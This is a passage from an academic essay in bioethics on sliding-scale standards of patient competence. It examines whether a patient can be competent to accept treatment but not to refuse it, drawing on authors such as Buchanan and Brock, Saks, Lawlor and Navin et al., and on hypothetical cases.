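The starving man meets nearly all the requirements in the usual definitions of competence. A sliding scale would probably have to permit his refusal if it were applied honestly and its highest standard could be met. A defender of the scale could argue that depression has damaged some ability that Culver and Gert's definition leaves out, such as the ability to care about his own future, but would need evidence of the damage other than the refusal. Culver and Gert reject the sliding scale, yet they would treat him against his will. So opposing the sliding scale is different from opposing paternalism, though the literature often treats them as one position.

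### Who defines harm?

The legal scholar Elyn Saks objects that sliding scales hand to others the judgment that competence rules exist to protect. In *Competency to Refuse Treatment* (1991), she considers the proposal to demand more ability for "bad" decisions than for "good" ones and asks, "who is to define harm?" If the evaluator defines it, he uses his own values to limit the patient's liberty. Saks adds that varying the threshold at random would conflict less with the purpose of competence rules, because a random threshold at least doesn't imply that someone else knows better than the patient what is good for her.

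Miriam, a hypothetical Jehovah's Witness, is bleeding after a car accident. She has a 95% chance of survival with a transfusion and a 40% chance without one (these numbers are also invented). Pain and medication have clouded her thinking, and she scores 60. David Ziebart, himself a Witness, explains that Witnesses apply biblical principles to every part of life. Miriam believes that accepting blood would be a grave wrong against God, worse than dying.

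A surgeon believes that refusing blood adds 55 percentage points to a patient's risk of death. He sets the competence threshold at 75, she falls short, and a surrogate may authorize the transfusion. But by her own values, refusing is safer than accepting. If those values determined the stakes, the threshold for refusing might be 30, and she would easily meet it. The finding about her competence therefore depends on whose idea of harm is used, even if she and the surgeon agree on every medical fact.

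As a partial remedy, Saks considers applying the high threshold to both answers whenever a decision could have serious consequences. Miriam would then need 75 to accept blood as well as to refuse it, and the surgeon would not have to judge which answer is right. But he would still have to judge which decisions are serious. Suppose another Witness is recovering well from a routine operation, and her doctors offer a single unit of blood to get her home a day earlier. They would consider the decision minor, but she would consider it one of the gravest of her life.

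Buchanan and Brock defend the assessor's starting point. They argue that doctors' recommendations usually serve their patients' interests, so it is reasonable to presume that a refusal doesn't, as long as the patient can rebut the presumption. Ten publications in Berens and Kim's review make a similar reply. The presumption gives the surgeon a good reason to ask Miriam why she is refusing. Once she has told him, he knows that it doesn't fit her, so it can't justify holding her to 75.

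Measuring harm by the patient's own values from the start could leave a patient unprotected when those values result from an illness. A man whose delirium has convinced him overnight that God forbids transfusions would also regard refusal as the safe choice, so a scale based on his values would lower the threshold for competence to refuse just when he most needed protection. Assessors can usually tell him apart from Miriam, but they rely partly on evidence from outside the interview, namely the card in her purse and her twenty years in a congregation.

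Another reply is that competence rules already trade freedom against welfare, so a different trade at high stakes is nothing new. Saks answers that the rules rest on a single judgment about welfare, that people should decide for themselves because they know themselves best and care most about how their lives go. The patient then makes all later judgments about welfare. Part of this answer is the evidentiary view that Pugh rejects, but Saks has another argument that doesn't depend on it. She suggests that if a decision's importance should affect the threshold at all, it should lower it, because people care more about consequential decisions and have to live with the results. Telling a man that he may choose his ice cream but not where he lives will probably hurt his self-respect more than taking away the ice cream would.

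Saks's own standard ignores the stakes. It requires that a patient be able to follow what her doctor tells her and that her beliefs not patently distort reality. Saks applies this to Mary Northern, who, like the patient in Hawkins and Charland's example, refused to let surgeons amputate her gangrenous feet. Northern believed that her feet were black from soot. In Saks's view, Northern could competently doubt that she would die without the operation, but she could not competently deny that her doctors believed it. Saks would therefore find Northern incompetent without weighing the harm. Miriam would pass if she can follow the explanation, because she denies nothing that her surgeon can show her. Many clinicians would find this standard too permissive, since it can allow a psychiatric patient to refuse medication because he doesn't believe he is ill. Saks later changed her position. Berens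 and Kim classify an article she published in 1999 as supporting a variable threshold, though in it she still warned that assessors would bring in their own values.

Culver and Gert would also protect Miriam, because they count a reason as adequate if any significant group of competent people does, and many other Witnesses accept hers. This is a less comfortable defense, since someone with the same beliefs but no fellow believers might not be protected. Drane's strictest standard also excludes purely private reasons. By contrast, *Can procedural and substantive elements of decisionmaking be reconciled* quotes English court rulings that a competent patient may refuse treatment for any reason, rational or irrational, or for none.

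### Agreement that isn't a decision

The same scale that makes it hard for Miriam to refuse can also set a very low standard for other patients' consent. Wicclair worried that, at the low end of the scale, people who can't make a decision will be treated as having made one as long as they agree. Four publications in the review raise this worry.

A low standard for consent can be risky even when the treatment seems good, because a patient who counts as competent has no surrogate. Suppose a man with advanced dementia nods when his doctor offers a new drug. If the nod is a competent consent, nobody has the job of asking whether the drug suits him or whether he would have wanted it. Doctors' proposals are also not always good. Saks cites a 1973 Michigan case in which doctors held out the hope of release to an institutionalized patient if experimental psychosurgery worked. A sliding scale should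 require a high level of ability for such consent, but it will do so only if the assessor recognizes the danger, and doctors tend to think the treatments they propose are worth the risk.

Den Hartogh's work suggests the reply that most patients who agree to recommended treatment are presumed competent and take no test, rather than passing a low one. He thinks testing everybody would be far more paternalistic than testing only when there is some reason for doubt. Saks, a critic of sliding scales, also sees sense in skipping the test when the treatment is routine or obviously beneficial, because a surrogate would almost certainly approve it. Winick goes further and defends the low standard itself, arguing that it gives impaired patients a say and also gets them treated.

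These are decent reasons for leaving most consenting patients alone, but they don't show that the man's nod was a decision. If a doctor has good evidence that he cannot follow the conversation, the presumption no longer applies. A sliding scale can allow for this by setting a minimum level of ability, below which agreement never counts as consent, however safe the treatment.

### What the two sides mean by competence

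Berens and Kim looked for the assumptions behind these disputes. They classified a publication as internalist if it held that competence depends only on the person's abilities, and as externalist if it held that competence also depends on circumstances such as risk. They also recorded whether each publication used a one-step or a two-step model, and whether it defined well-being mainly in an objective, shared sense or as the patient herself sees it.

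| Framework | Variable threshold | Variable evidence only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 publications | 22 | 12 | 7 |
| Externalist (17) | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Internalist (9) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| One-step (12) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-step (7) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Mainly objective well-being (15) | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Mainly subjective well-being (6) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Berens and Kim conclude that some of the debate comes from different starting definitions. That must be right, and the clean split between externalists and internalists is hardly a discovery, because someone who defines competence by abilities alone contradicts himself if he lets the threshold vary with risk. The numbers are also small. Wicclair wrote three of the nine internalist publications and three of the seven that use a two-step model, and 15 of the 41 publications took no clear position on externalism. Those 15 divide much more evenly,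 with six supporting a variable threshold, six supporting only variable evidence, and three supporting neither. Berens and Kim acknowledge that the coding required judgment.

The categories hide a dispute about what to do with patients, so the disagreement isn't only about a word. Saks's 1991 article and Culver and Gert's both fall under "neither", but Culver and Gert would force treatment on the starving man. Saks assumes that the law should override only incompetent people, and on her standard he is probably competent. Culver and Gert agree with Buchanan and Brock that a grave enough harm can help to justify overruling someone, but disagree with them about what to call it.

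The rows on well-being are more informative, because a variable threshold does not by definition require an objective view of well-being. Most writers who judge harm by shared standards support a variable threshold, while most who judge it by the patient's own standards do not. The second group has only six publications, so this is weak evidence that Saks found a real source of the disagreement.

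### A sliding scale meant to keep others out

In *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* (2017), the political philosopher Joseph Roberts uses the sliding scale to protect people from paternalism. Much like Hawkins and Charland, he thinks many theories of autonomy would disqualify too many ordinary patients. He would instead ask whether the person is competent, and give every competent person a right to non-interference.

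To demonstrate competence, a person must show that she can acquire knowledge, choose effective means to her ends, and form and revise a plan for her life. The riskier the decision, the better she must do these things. In one example, Maude wants a surgeon to amputate her leg because she thinks she would be more comfortable with only one. The surgeon postpones the operation while several practitioners interview her. Maude explains her reasons and shows that she knows the medical risks and the inconvenience of losing the leg. The practitioners find her competent, and the surgeon amputates. Barry makes the same request and fails the assessment. His doctors then recommend in his records that no other surgeon perform the amputation.

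Roberts distinguishes three kinds of interference in these cases. Interviewing Maude is *checking*, postponing the operation is *temporary blocking*, and the recommendation in Barry's records is *permanent blocking*. A right against permanent blocking alone would not be enough for Maude, because doctors could respect it and still ruin her plans by assessing her again every time she came back. People care about when their projects happen as well as whether they do. Roberts therefore holds that once Maude has demonstrated her competence, she has a right against all three.

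Roberts's account does not let others overrule a choice merely because they dislike it. Few surgeons would like Maude's plan, but they have to stop interfering once she has passed the interviews. Someone equally sure of what she wants but worse at explaining herself might never get this protection. Whoever sets the threshold also decides how many people the right protects, so Roberts's account needs a highest standard that people can meet as much as Brock's does.

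### Dropping the concept, or the demand for reasons

A more radical response is to stop using findings of competence to decide who has authority. The bioethicists Daniel Fogal and Ben Schwan propose this in *Ditching decision-making capacity* (Fogal and Schwan, 2023), using two hypothetical patients, Hansel and Gretel. Both are forty, have moderate paranoia and mania, and have just recovered from sepsis that began in an infected toe. Their doctors recommend amputating the toe, but both refuse, partly because paranoia makes them distrust the doctors and partly because they dislike the idea of having a toe cut off. Their abilities are identical and their decisions equally complex. But Hansel has diabetes and respiratory disease, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, while doctors could treat another bout in Gretel.

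Fogal and Schwan think that doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal. On a sliding scale, he is incompetent and she is competent, which gives this result, but they object to that explanation. Hansel's refusal is as much his own as Gretel's is hers, despite his weaker lungs. High stakes can undermine a person's self-control, as with a poker player who compulsively folds whenever the bets get large, but that hasn't happened to Hansel. If respect for autonomy is what protects Gretel, then overruling Hansel is paternalism, and the finding of incompetence hides it. The finding also can't justify taking the decision away from him, because the assessor has already weighed his autonomy against his welfare to reach it.

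A supporter of the standard view could say that Hansel's refusal is not autonomous *enough* to deserve respect. Fogal and Schwan reply that Gretel's is no more autonomous, so there would be no reason to respect hers either. This may not follow. Even if Gretel has no authority over the decision, holding her down and removing her toe would frighten her and destroy what trust she has left, and a surrogate could sensibly decide that avoiding a treatable infection isn't worth that. But the surrogate would then be leaving her toe alone for the sake of her welfare, and most people who would respect her refusal probably think they owe her that respect.

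Fogal and Schwan would have doctors write down the patient's abilities, the risks and benefits, and why these do or don't justify letting her decide, without a separate verdict on competence. They also want a new, psychometrically validated measure of degrees of autonomy that doesn't depend on the stakes. It would be one input among several, and they leave its design to future work. Den Hartogh reaches a similar conclusion and would also give up the sharp distinction between hard and soft paternalism. He points out that a woman with dementia whose carers won't let her cook or spend her own money feels the same loss of respect as anyone else would, so calling the interference soft doesn't answer the objection to it.

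The obvious worry is that patients whose autonomy is weighed as one consideration among several have less to cite against their doctors than patients who have passed a yes-or-no test. Fogal and Schwan allow for a level of autonomy, which most adults can reach, above which the patient's decision prevails in practice. With that addition, their proposal protects most people about as well as a sliding scale whose highest standard they can meet. Below that level, the stakes still help determine who decides, but the doctors have to say so.

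The psychiatrist Jacob Appel builds on their criticism but objects to a different part of the standard test. In *Irrational People Have Rights Too* (2026), Appel argues that requiring patients to reason well is an anomaly, because the law lets people make other high-stakes social and economic decisions without meeting that requirement. The requirement also takes authority away from people who have held a strong preference for years but can't explain it to a doctor's satisfaction. Appel proposes that assessors rely on the patient's values where they know them, and otherwise on whether her preferences have been consistent.

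This approach would work well for Miriam. Her values are on record, so it would hardly matter that medication had made her inarticulate. It would also help the patient who wants what Maude wants but explains it badly. It may help less with Hansel. His distrust of doctors could be as long-standing as his paranoia, and if so, consistency with his past attitudes would not show whether the refusal came from him or from the illness. Joe may never have thought about cancer surgery before this week. If he has no settled preference to consult, someone still has to judge how well he is thinking now.

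## What is wrong with being competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it?

Suppose an assessor talks to Joe and gives him 60 on the invented scale of decision-making ability. Joe has a 2% chance of dying with the operation and a 60% chance without it (these numbers are invented too). Accepting lowers his risk of death by 58 percentage points, so on Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale the threshold for accepting is low, say 30. Refusing raises his risk by the same amount, so the threshold for refusing is high, say 75. Joe's score of 60 is between the two thresholds, so he is competent if he accepts, and the surgeon operates on his authority, but he is incompetent if he refuses, and a surrogate decides.

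The problem does not depend on exactly where the thresholds are set. Let T(r) be the level of ability a person needs to be competent to choose an option with risk r. If T rises with r, and refusing is riskier than accepting, then T(accept) is lower than T(refuse). Anyone whose ability is at least T(accept) but below T(refuse) is competent to accept the treatment but not to refuse it. Moving the thresholds closer together shrinks this group, but only making them equal guarantees that no one is in it.

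Ruth faced two decisions, each with its own options, and was competent to choose an antibiotic but not to stop her life support. Although Joe's case sounds similar, he faces only one decision. Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence*, calls an asymmetry like Ruth's choice-set-dependent and one like Joe's choice-dependent. The objection in this section is to choice-dependent asymmetry.

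The gap can also appear when a patient's illness changes but his understanding doesn't. Culver and Gert imagine a depressed doctor who falls ill, wants to die, and refuses all treatment. He understands his options as well as the colleagues treating him do. While the illness is disabling but not dangerous, he meets Drane's middle standard, which applies whether he accepts or refuses. Once the illness becomes life-threatening, accepting treatment falls under Drane's most lenient standard and refusing it under the strictest, which requires him to give reasons that aren't purely private. If he won't give any, he is no longer competent to refuse.

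Buchanan and Brock saw that their view had this consequence and accepted it. Many others think it refutes the sliding scale. Berens and Kim found the objection in 11 of the 41 publications they reviewed. The philosopher John Harris called the idea "palpable nonsense".

### The objection, premise by premise

Mark Wicclair, Culver and Gert, Gita Cale and Neil Manson all object to the asymmetry. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

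1. Accepting a treatment and refusing it are two answers to one question.
2. To answer that question competently, a person must be able to compare what will happen if she has the treatment with what will happen if she doesn't.
3. So she needs the same information, and the same ability to use it, whichever answer she gives.
4. How much ability counts as enough depends only on what it takes to answer the question.
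5. So anyone who is competent to accept the treatment is competent to refuse it, and the reverse.

The first premise seems true, though one could object that Joe needs to think about alternatives, such as radiotherapy or regular scans, only if he refuses surgery. But if he accepts without knowing that there are alternatives, he hasn't chosen surgery over them. Schöne-Seifert makes the general point that evaluating an option involves comparing it with the others available, however many there are.

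The second premise is also plausible. Manson, whom Pugh quotes, says that deciding rationally about a course of action also requires comprehending "the implications of inaction". Schöne-Seifert adds that the chance of benefiting from a treatment corresponds to the risk of losing that benefit without it, so a patient who understands one has mostly understood the other.

Schöne-Seifert tests the premise on a politician who is asked to take charge of nuclear energy policy just after the Fukushima disaster and declines because she knows she lacks the expertise. The politician is clearly competent to decline. Schöne-Seifert argues that she was also competent to accept, and that denying this confuses running nuclear policy with deciding whether to take the job. To decide either way, the politician needs a rough idea of what the job requires and what could go wrong. Accepting would have been a bad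 decision, but one she was competent to make. This seems right, and it is easy to make the same mistake about Joe, whose refusal might also be a bad decision that he is competent to make.

The third premise can hold even though grave risks take more understanding. Scott (2007), in *Informed Consent and Respect for Autonomy*, distinguishes an indirect effect of risk, which gives a patient more to understand, from a direct effect, which raises the ability she needs even when there is nothing more to understand. The indirect effect can't produce the asymmetry. Joe's 60% chance of dying is the main reason to have the operation, so he has to understand it to accept as well as to refuse. Only the direct effect makes the two thresholds differ, and Scott concludes that a direct link between risk and ability is incompatible with respect for autonomy.

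Culver and Gert describe a man whose case is harder for the third premise. He is seriously depressed and drugs have failed. He knows that electroconvulsive therapy would probably cure him (they put the chance at 60 to 70% or more) and that leaving his depression untreated carries a 20 to 30% risk of death. He wants to live. He calls his fear of the procedure stupid, but he still can't bring himself to sign the consent form. He knows the same things whichever answer he gives, but his fear prevents only consent. If he signed, nobody would doubt his consent, whereas his refusal goes against his own judgment of what is best. So there may be a reason to accept his consent and question his refusal, even if the threshold for competence is fixed.

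Culver and Gert would call the man competent and overrule him anyway, as they would with the starving man. Whether or not he is competent, his case gives the sliding scale little support, because the evidence against his refusal is a fear that he admits to and disowns, and Joe has no such fear.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Lawlor (2016), in *Cake or Death?*, points out that "competent to accept but not to refuse" can mean either that the patient is *less able* to refuse than to accept, or that he is equally able to do both but has to clear a higher bar to refuse. Lawlor rejects the first reading and says he has never seen anyone defend it. Joe's ability is 60 for both answers. The first three premises show that it can't drop when he says no, and a supporter of the sliding scale can accept this, but she denies that the bar must stay where it is.

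Lawlor thinks that Harris, and Culver and Gert, missed this, and that their arguments work only against the claim about ability. That seems a little unfair to Culver and Gert, because their definition of competence supplies the fourth premise. They define competence as requiring only understanding and appreciation, and complain that Buchanan and Brock never show why this definition is inadequate for some decisions. But they can't show that their opponents' view is incoherent by relying on a definition their opponents reject. The objection succeeds if competence is whatever ability a person needs to decide autonomously, as Pugh holds, because the fourth premise then follows. But if competence also depends on what is at stake, the premise is false, and having different standards for accepting and refusing the same treatment may be unjustified but isn't contradictory.

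### Is Joe competent before he answers?

Another version of the incoherence charge doesn't need the fourth premise. For Buchanan and Brock, a finding of competence separates patients who keep the right to accept *or* refuse treatment from those who need a surrogate. Suppose Joe has heard everything and asked for a night to think. He has the authority to decide only if he is going to say yes. Graber, quoted by Berens and Kim, concludes that there is "no sense to be made" of the claim that such a patient either has or lacks capacity.

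Culver and Gert go further and argue that where accepting is rational and refusing is seriously irrational, nobody could count as competent before choosing, because a refusal would always make the patient incompetent. This is too strong, because a patient who scores 80 clears both the bar for accepting and the higher bar for refusing. She has full authority over the operation, provided that assessors don't raise the higher bar when they hear her answer. The problem affects only patients who, like Joe, score between the two bars.

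For those patients, a supporter of the sliding scale can drop the phrase "competent to decide" and speak only of competence to accept and competence to refuse. That is consistent, but assessors would then have to either wait for the patient's answer before finishing their work or report a result such as "competent if he agrees", which doesn't tell anyone who is in charge of the decision overnight.

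Culver and Gert also show how strange the results can look over a single day. The starving man who refuses electroconvulsive therapy wakes up slightly less hopeless and agrees to the treatment and to a drip. He has learned no new facts and thinks no better than he did yesterday. His doctors prepare to go ahead, and nobody questions his competence. Just before they insert the drip, his mood dips and he refuses again. If he meets a sliding scale's standard for consenting but not its higher standard for refusing, he has been incompetent, competent and incompetent again. A change of mood is a change in the person, but these classifications depend on his answers, not his mood. They would be the same if he had changed his answers by tossing a coin.

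### Permission that can only be given

Even if the rule about Joe is coherent, it may treat him badly. His doctors ask whether he will have the operation. He thinks about it, says yes, and signs. If he had said no, they would have turned to his sister, who has already told them she wants him to have it, so the operation would have gone ahead either way.

Lawlor argues that in a case like this Joe has no choice. If one of two options isn't available, he can't have chosen between them. At most he chose between having the operation willingly and having it against his will. Manson's *When is a choice not a choice?* (2016) discusses the charge that such questions are "sham offers" when put to adolescents, whom some legal systems allow to consent to treatment but not always to refuse it.

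If Joe's sister had been undecided, or had thought that forcing surgery on him would do him more harm than good, his consent could have determined whether he had the operation. So the charge against the sliding scale applies most clearly when the people who will decide in Joe's place have already made up their minds.

This moral charge is separate from the charge of incoherence, as Manson's example of a shared bank account helps to show. Suppose either of two holders can authorize a payment. One holder's consent is enough to release the money, but her refusal doesn't prevent the other from releasing it. This arrangement is coherent, and neither holder's competence is in doubt. It also seems fair, but perhaps only because, as Manson suggests, the holders may have agreed to share the power. They presumably also know the rules. Joe hasn't agreed to any such arrangement, and he probably thinks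 he can stop the operation by saying no.

### What can the doctor honestly say?

If Joe's doctors already know that he scores 60 and needs 75 to refuse, they mislead him by asking whether he wants surgery, because the question implies that either answer will count. Lawlor says that this would be deception even if the sliding scale could be successfully defended, because a doctor can be right that a patient is incompetent to refuse and still lie to him about it.

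The doctors could avoid the lie by telling Joe that his sister has authorized the operation, that they think she is right, and that they would like him to agree. They would be asking for his cooperation, which may be kind, but they couldn't then write in his notes that he consented in the usual sense. They would also be treating him as incompetent before he had said anything, although the sliding scale was supposed to leave him in charge if he accepted.

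Lawlor thinks doctors are in a better position when they don't yet know how able the patient is. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Wilks, in which a nurse offers treatment to a 76-year-old man in hospital. If the man accepts, nobody makes a special effort to test his competence. If he refuses, the staff test it thoroughly. The nurse can truthfully tell him in advance that treatment will start if he agrees, and that if he refuses, someone may need to look more closely at how he is making the decision. The offer is real because his refusal may still turn out to be binding.

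This seems right about honesty. But a patient who hears that refusing will lead to an interview with a psychiatrist may consent to avoid it, especially if he is tired or frightened of losing control of his affairs. The warning is true, but it also puts pressure on him. Lawlor's account also gives hospitals an awkward incentive not to assess patients in advance, because staff can ask an open question in good faith only while they don't know whether the patient would pass. A doctor who has already assessed Joe carefully is therefore in a worse position to ask him what he wants than one who hasn't assessed him.

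After the operation, Joe might ask whether he could have refused. If he scored 60, he could have said no, but his doctors would then have asked his sister to decide, so he might reasonably wonder why they had asked him first.

### When yes is the harder answer

Critics usually discuss patients who are competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, because doctors mostly offer treatments that are good for their patients. The derivation applies equally to patients who are competent to refuse a treatment but not to accept it, as Buchanan and Brock say.

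Suppose Joe's cancer is slow-growing, and he will probably live for another fifteen years without treatment. Researchers invite him to join a trial of an experimental drug that kills one patient in ten and may help one in twenty. Accepting now requires a score of 75 and refusing requires 30, so with the same score of 60 he is competent to refuse but not to accept. If he says yes, a surrogate has to decide whether he may join, and will probably keep him out.

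The charge of incoherence is exactly as strong here as it was with the operation, because Joe has one question to answer and needs to make the same comparison whether he says yes or no. Yet most people would probably find this result much less troubling, and many would welcome it for a patient like the one offered psychosurgery in Saks's Michigan case. This is probably because nobody touches Joe against his will when a surrogate turns down the trial. He loses an option he may badly want, but he keeps control over his body. If so, part of the discomfort about the original asymmetry comes from the forced operation that may follow, not from the logic of competence.

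### Refusing without comparing

In *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions*, Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2021) reject the second premise of the objection, at least for refusals. They describe Mrs. P, a 77-year-old with dementia, kidney disease and several other serious conditions. She comes to hospital from a nursing home after five days of refusing food and medication and saying she "just wants to die". With dialysis, drugs and feeding, she would probably live to leave the hospital. She wants to go home and have no more procedures or tubes.

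A psychiatrist and the attending physician find Mrs. P incompetent. She can't explain her options or weigh them, and she doesn't know what the catheter in her chest is for. Because refusal would probably kill her, they also hold her to a high threshold for competence. Her daughter, who visits often and understands the doctors' advice, consents on her behalf. The staff have to sedate and restrain Mrs. P to give her dialysis and insert a feeding tube through her nose. She dislodges the tube, and the doctors propose another that goes directly into her stomach.

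Navin and colleagues agree that Mrs. P lacks *comparative* competence, the ability to understand all the options and weigh them against each other. But they think a person who lacks it can still make an informed refusal in either of two ways.

A *burdens-based* refusal requires an overriding objection to at least one burden that comes with every treatment on offer. If no foreseeable benefit could make up for another tube, the patient doesn't need to know how feeding tubes differ. Navin and colleagues compare her to someone who hates moving house so much that he won't look at other properties. His decision to stay is informed enough even though he knows nothing about their price or location.

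A *goals-based* refusal requires an overriding goal that treatment would frustrate, such as dying naturally or going home. The comparison is with a committed celibate, who can turn down every potential partner without learning anything about them.

Navin and colleagues think either kind of refusal should have as much authority as one from a patient who can compare everything. The staff would first have to check that Mrs. P consistently gives the same reason, that no delusion, mental illness or outside pressure explains it, and that she understands in a general way how grave the consequences could be. They would also need evidence that the reason is overriding, which could come from her own explanation, now or in the past, or from the way she has lived. Navin and colleagues ask for more proof here than they would from other patients because someone has already found that her thinking is impaired.

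If they are right, some refusals that will probably end in death need less ability than the standard test requires, which is nearly the opposite of what a sliding scale implies. They leave open whether the same reasoning applies to consent. It might, since a woman who wants above all to live until her grandchild is born could accept whatever will keep her alive. Unlike Mrs. P, who only has to recognize that something is a treatment, she has to know which treatments serve her goal, but she could leave that to her doctors. Scott argues that a patient can autonomously ask her doctors to decide for her, and that others should respect this.

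Both kinds of refusal still involve some comparison, however. If Mrs. P's objection to tubes is overriding, she would rather die than have another one, and she can't hold that view without some grasp of both. Navin and colleagues accept something close to this when they discuss children. A child who hates needles and refuses every vaccine doesn't make a burdens-based refusal unless she understands what she could lose by refusing all needles. So a weaker form of the second premise still holds, in which the patient must compare what matters most to her with what she stands to lose but doesn't have to compare every option in detail.

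It is unclear whether Mrs. P can do even that. "I just want to go home" could mean that she accepts that she will die if she leaves, or that she thinks she will be fine at home. Joe would be easier to judge if he had told his family for years that no surgeon would ever cut him open, whatever the consequences. Navin and colleagues would check that he still meant it and knew that he could die. If both were true, his refusal could be binding even though he scores only 60 at comparing his options.

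## Can the asymmetry be defended or avoided?

Berens and Kim found replies to the objection in 15 of the 41 publications they reviewed, and some of the replies contradict each other. A few authors accept that Joe can be competent to agree to his operation but not to refuse it. Others say that agreeing and refusing are two separate decisions. Some keep the sliding scale but give both answers the same threshold, and others say that a refusal should affect only whether anyone assesses the patient.

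### Accepting the asymmetry

Buchanan and Brock treat the asymmetry as a consequence of their view rather than a problem for it. If a patient is competent to consent to a treatment, they write, "it does not follow that the patient is competent to refuse it". This is consistent with their view that competence depends partly on the stakes. Accepting the asymmetry also has a practical advantage. Joe, who scores 60, can consent to a good operation himself, even if nobody can reach his sister.

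That answers the charge of incoherence, but not the complaint that Joe's doctors are asking him a question to which only one answer counts. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry still has to explain what the doctors should say to Joe.

Brock also argued in 1991 that a patient might be competent to consent but not to refuse, because the two choices come from different processes of reasoning. Berens and Kim quote his claim that the processes must differ, "if for no other reason than that they result in different choices".

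This is not very convincing, because the quality of people's reasoning doesn't follow the riskiness of what they choose. Two patients could understand Joe's operation and reason about it equally well, yet one could refuse because he dreads surgery slightly more. He would be no less able to decide than the other. Sometimes a refusal does come from worse reasoning. If Joe refuses because he thinks that cutting into a tumour always spreads it, and no explanation changes his mind, an assessor has grounds to doubt his competence. But that doubt comes from his mistake, so there is no need to raise the threshold. People also agree to treatment for terrible reasons. A man who consents because the surgeon has the same birthday as his late wife has reasoned badly about a safe choice.

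The philosopher Ian Wilks made the more promising point that judging a safe option can take far less insight than judging a riskier one that offers more. Someone can choose a savings account over a friend's new company without understanding the company's accounts, but she probably needs to understand them if she invests in it. But this applies only when a person can recognize the safe option without assessing the alternative, and Joe has to know how dangerous refusing is before he can see that the operation is safer.

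### The acrobat and the cake

Wilks's best-known example is an acrobat "of middling reliability" who can sensibly walk a tightrope with a safety net but would be foolhardy to walk the same rope without one. Wilks thinks it is good English to say that she is competent to walk the rope in the first case and not in the second, even though her skill is the same in both. He thinks that if the stakes alone can affect whether an acrobat is competent, they can also affect whether a patient is.

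Manson raised two objections, which Lawlor tries to answer. The first is that Wilks confuses being competent to walk a tightrope with being competent to *decide* to walk it. An acrobat may be foolish to go up without a net and still be fully able to make that decision. Lawlor replies that Wilks is talking only about the acrobat's skill on the rope. He thinks the example is still relevant because making a decision is like any other task, in that we can ask both how difficult it is and how much depends on it.

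Manson's other objection is that walking with a net and walking without one are two tasks, whereas Joe has one decision with two possible answers. Lawlor takes this objection more seriously, so he looks for a better example.

Joe also differs from the acrobat in that practice makes walking without a net less dangerous for her, while understanding his situation better wouldn't make refusing the operation less dangerous for him. He has a 60% chance of dying if he refuses, whether he scores 60 or 95. Greater understanding would instead reduce the chance that he refuses by mistake, when he would have agreed if he had thought more clearly. A higher threshold would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also override people who score 60 and aren't making a mistake.

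Lawlor's replacement comes from the comedian Eddie Izzard, who imagines a Church of England Inquisition that offers its prisoners a choice of cake or death. This is a single decision with two options, and it is about as easy as a decision can be, but one option is far graver than the other. Lawlor sees nothing incoherent in requiring more competence of a prisoner who chooses death than of one who chooses cake.

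The example separates the difficulty of a decision from its consequences and shows that someone could set thresholds by the consequences without contradiction, but it is less clear that anyone should. Lawlor describes a man who answers "death" without knowing what the word means. He is trying to lose weight and supposes that death must be less fattening than cake. Somebody should obviously check that he understands before shooting him. But his problem is that he hasn't understood the question, not that he lacks some extra ability that grave choices require. Lawlor agrees that on any plausible standard he would be no more competent to choose cake.

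Suppose instead that the prisoner knows exactly what death is, is already dying in great pain, and calmly explains that he would rather die now. It is hard to say what further ability he would need to choose competently. People who feel uneasy about a prisoner asking for death may simply suspect that he has misheard, is joking or is ill. Misunderstanding and illness are reasons to doubt that he meets the ordinary standard of competence, and a joke isn't a choice at all, but none of these shows that he has to meet a higher standard.

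### Six things the word can mean

Lawlor is more useful on what people mean by an asymmetry between consent and refusal. He finds at least six meanings. Applied to Joe, they are:

- **Degrees of competence.** Joe is less able to refuse the operation than to agree to it.
- **Standards of competence.** Joe is equally able to do both, but he has to clear a higher bar to refuse. Lawlor thinks that Wilks is right to defend this.
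- **Choice.** Joe has a choice between agreeing and refusing, but he can't have the second option. Lawlor says this is impossible.
- **Permissibility.** Joe's doctors may act on his answer if he agrees, but not if he refuses.
- **Legal rights.** The law lets Joe consent but doesn't let him refuse. Adolescents are in roughly this position in many jurisdictions.
- **Care in testing.** The doctors look harder at Joe's competence if he refuses. Lawlor expects most people to find this uncontroversial, and would be very surprised if even Harris called it nonsense.

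The list resolves at least one apparent disagreement. Harris and Manson both reject an asymmetry of competence. Manson takes himself to be arguing against Harris, but he defends asymmetries of choice, permissibility and legal rights, which were not Harris's target.

It also shows that little follows from defending the higher bar. Joe's doctors might be entitled to require more ability for a refusal, but this wouldn't entitle them to offer him a choice they won't honour. Lawlor thinks doctors can honestly treat consent and refusal differently before they know how competent the patient is, but he justifies this by the extra care in testing, not by the higher bar. So he defends different standards for the two answers but hardly uses them when he says what doctors should do.

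Wilks thought this distinction was unreal. He argued that if an assessor checks less carefully whether people meet a standard, more people will pass without meeting it, just as a teacher who sets an easier exam lowers the standard for a grade. Lawlor answered with the example of the man who didn't know the word "death". If he had happened to say "cake", it would have been fine to give him some without asking any questions. His competence wouldn't have mattered in that case, but he still wouldn't have met even a low standard of competence, because he didn't understand what he was choosing between.

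This seems right about giving someone a slice of cake, which takes little authority, but a surgeon needs somebody's authorization to operate. If a patient says yes without understanding the question, his answer doesn't authorize the operation, even if it would be the best thing for him, and the surgeon should have asked somebody else.

### Does competence mean choosing safely?

In 2022, Neil Pickering, Giles Newton-Howes and Simon Walker published a reply to Lawlor, which Douglas (2022) summarizes in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*. They suspect that the acrobat example relies on confusing competence with safety. A net under the acrobat makes her safer but no better at walking on ropes. If people distinguished the two, they might no longer be inclined to say that she becomes competent when the net goes up.

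Lawlor does not seem to have answered this in print, but Pugh suggests a reply he might give. When we call a tightrope walker competent, we partly mean that they can cross without getting badly hurt, so competence and safety are connected in that case. Critics would then have to explain why competence to decide should be different.

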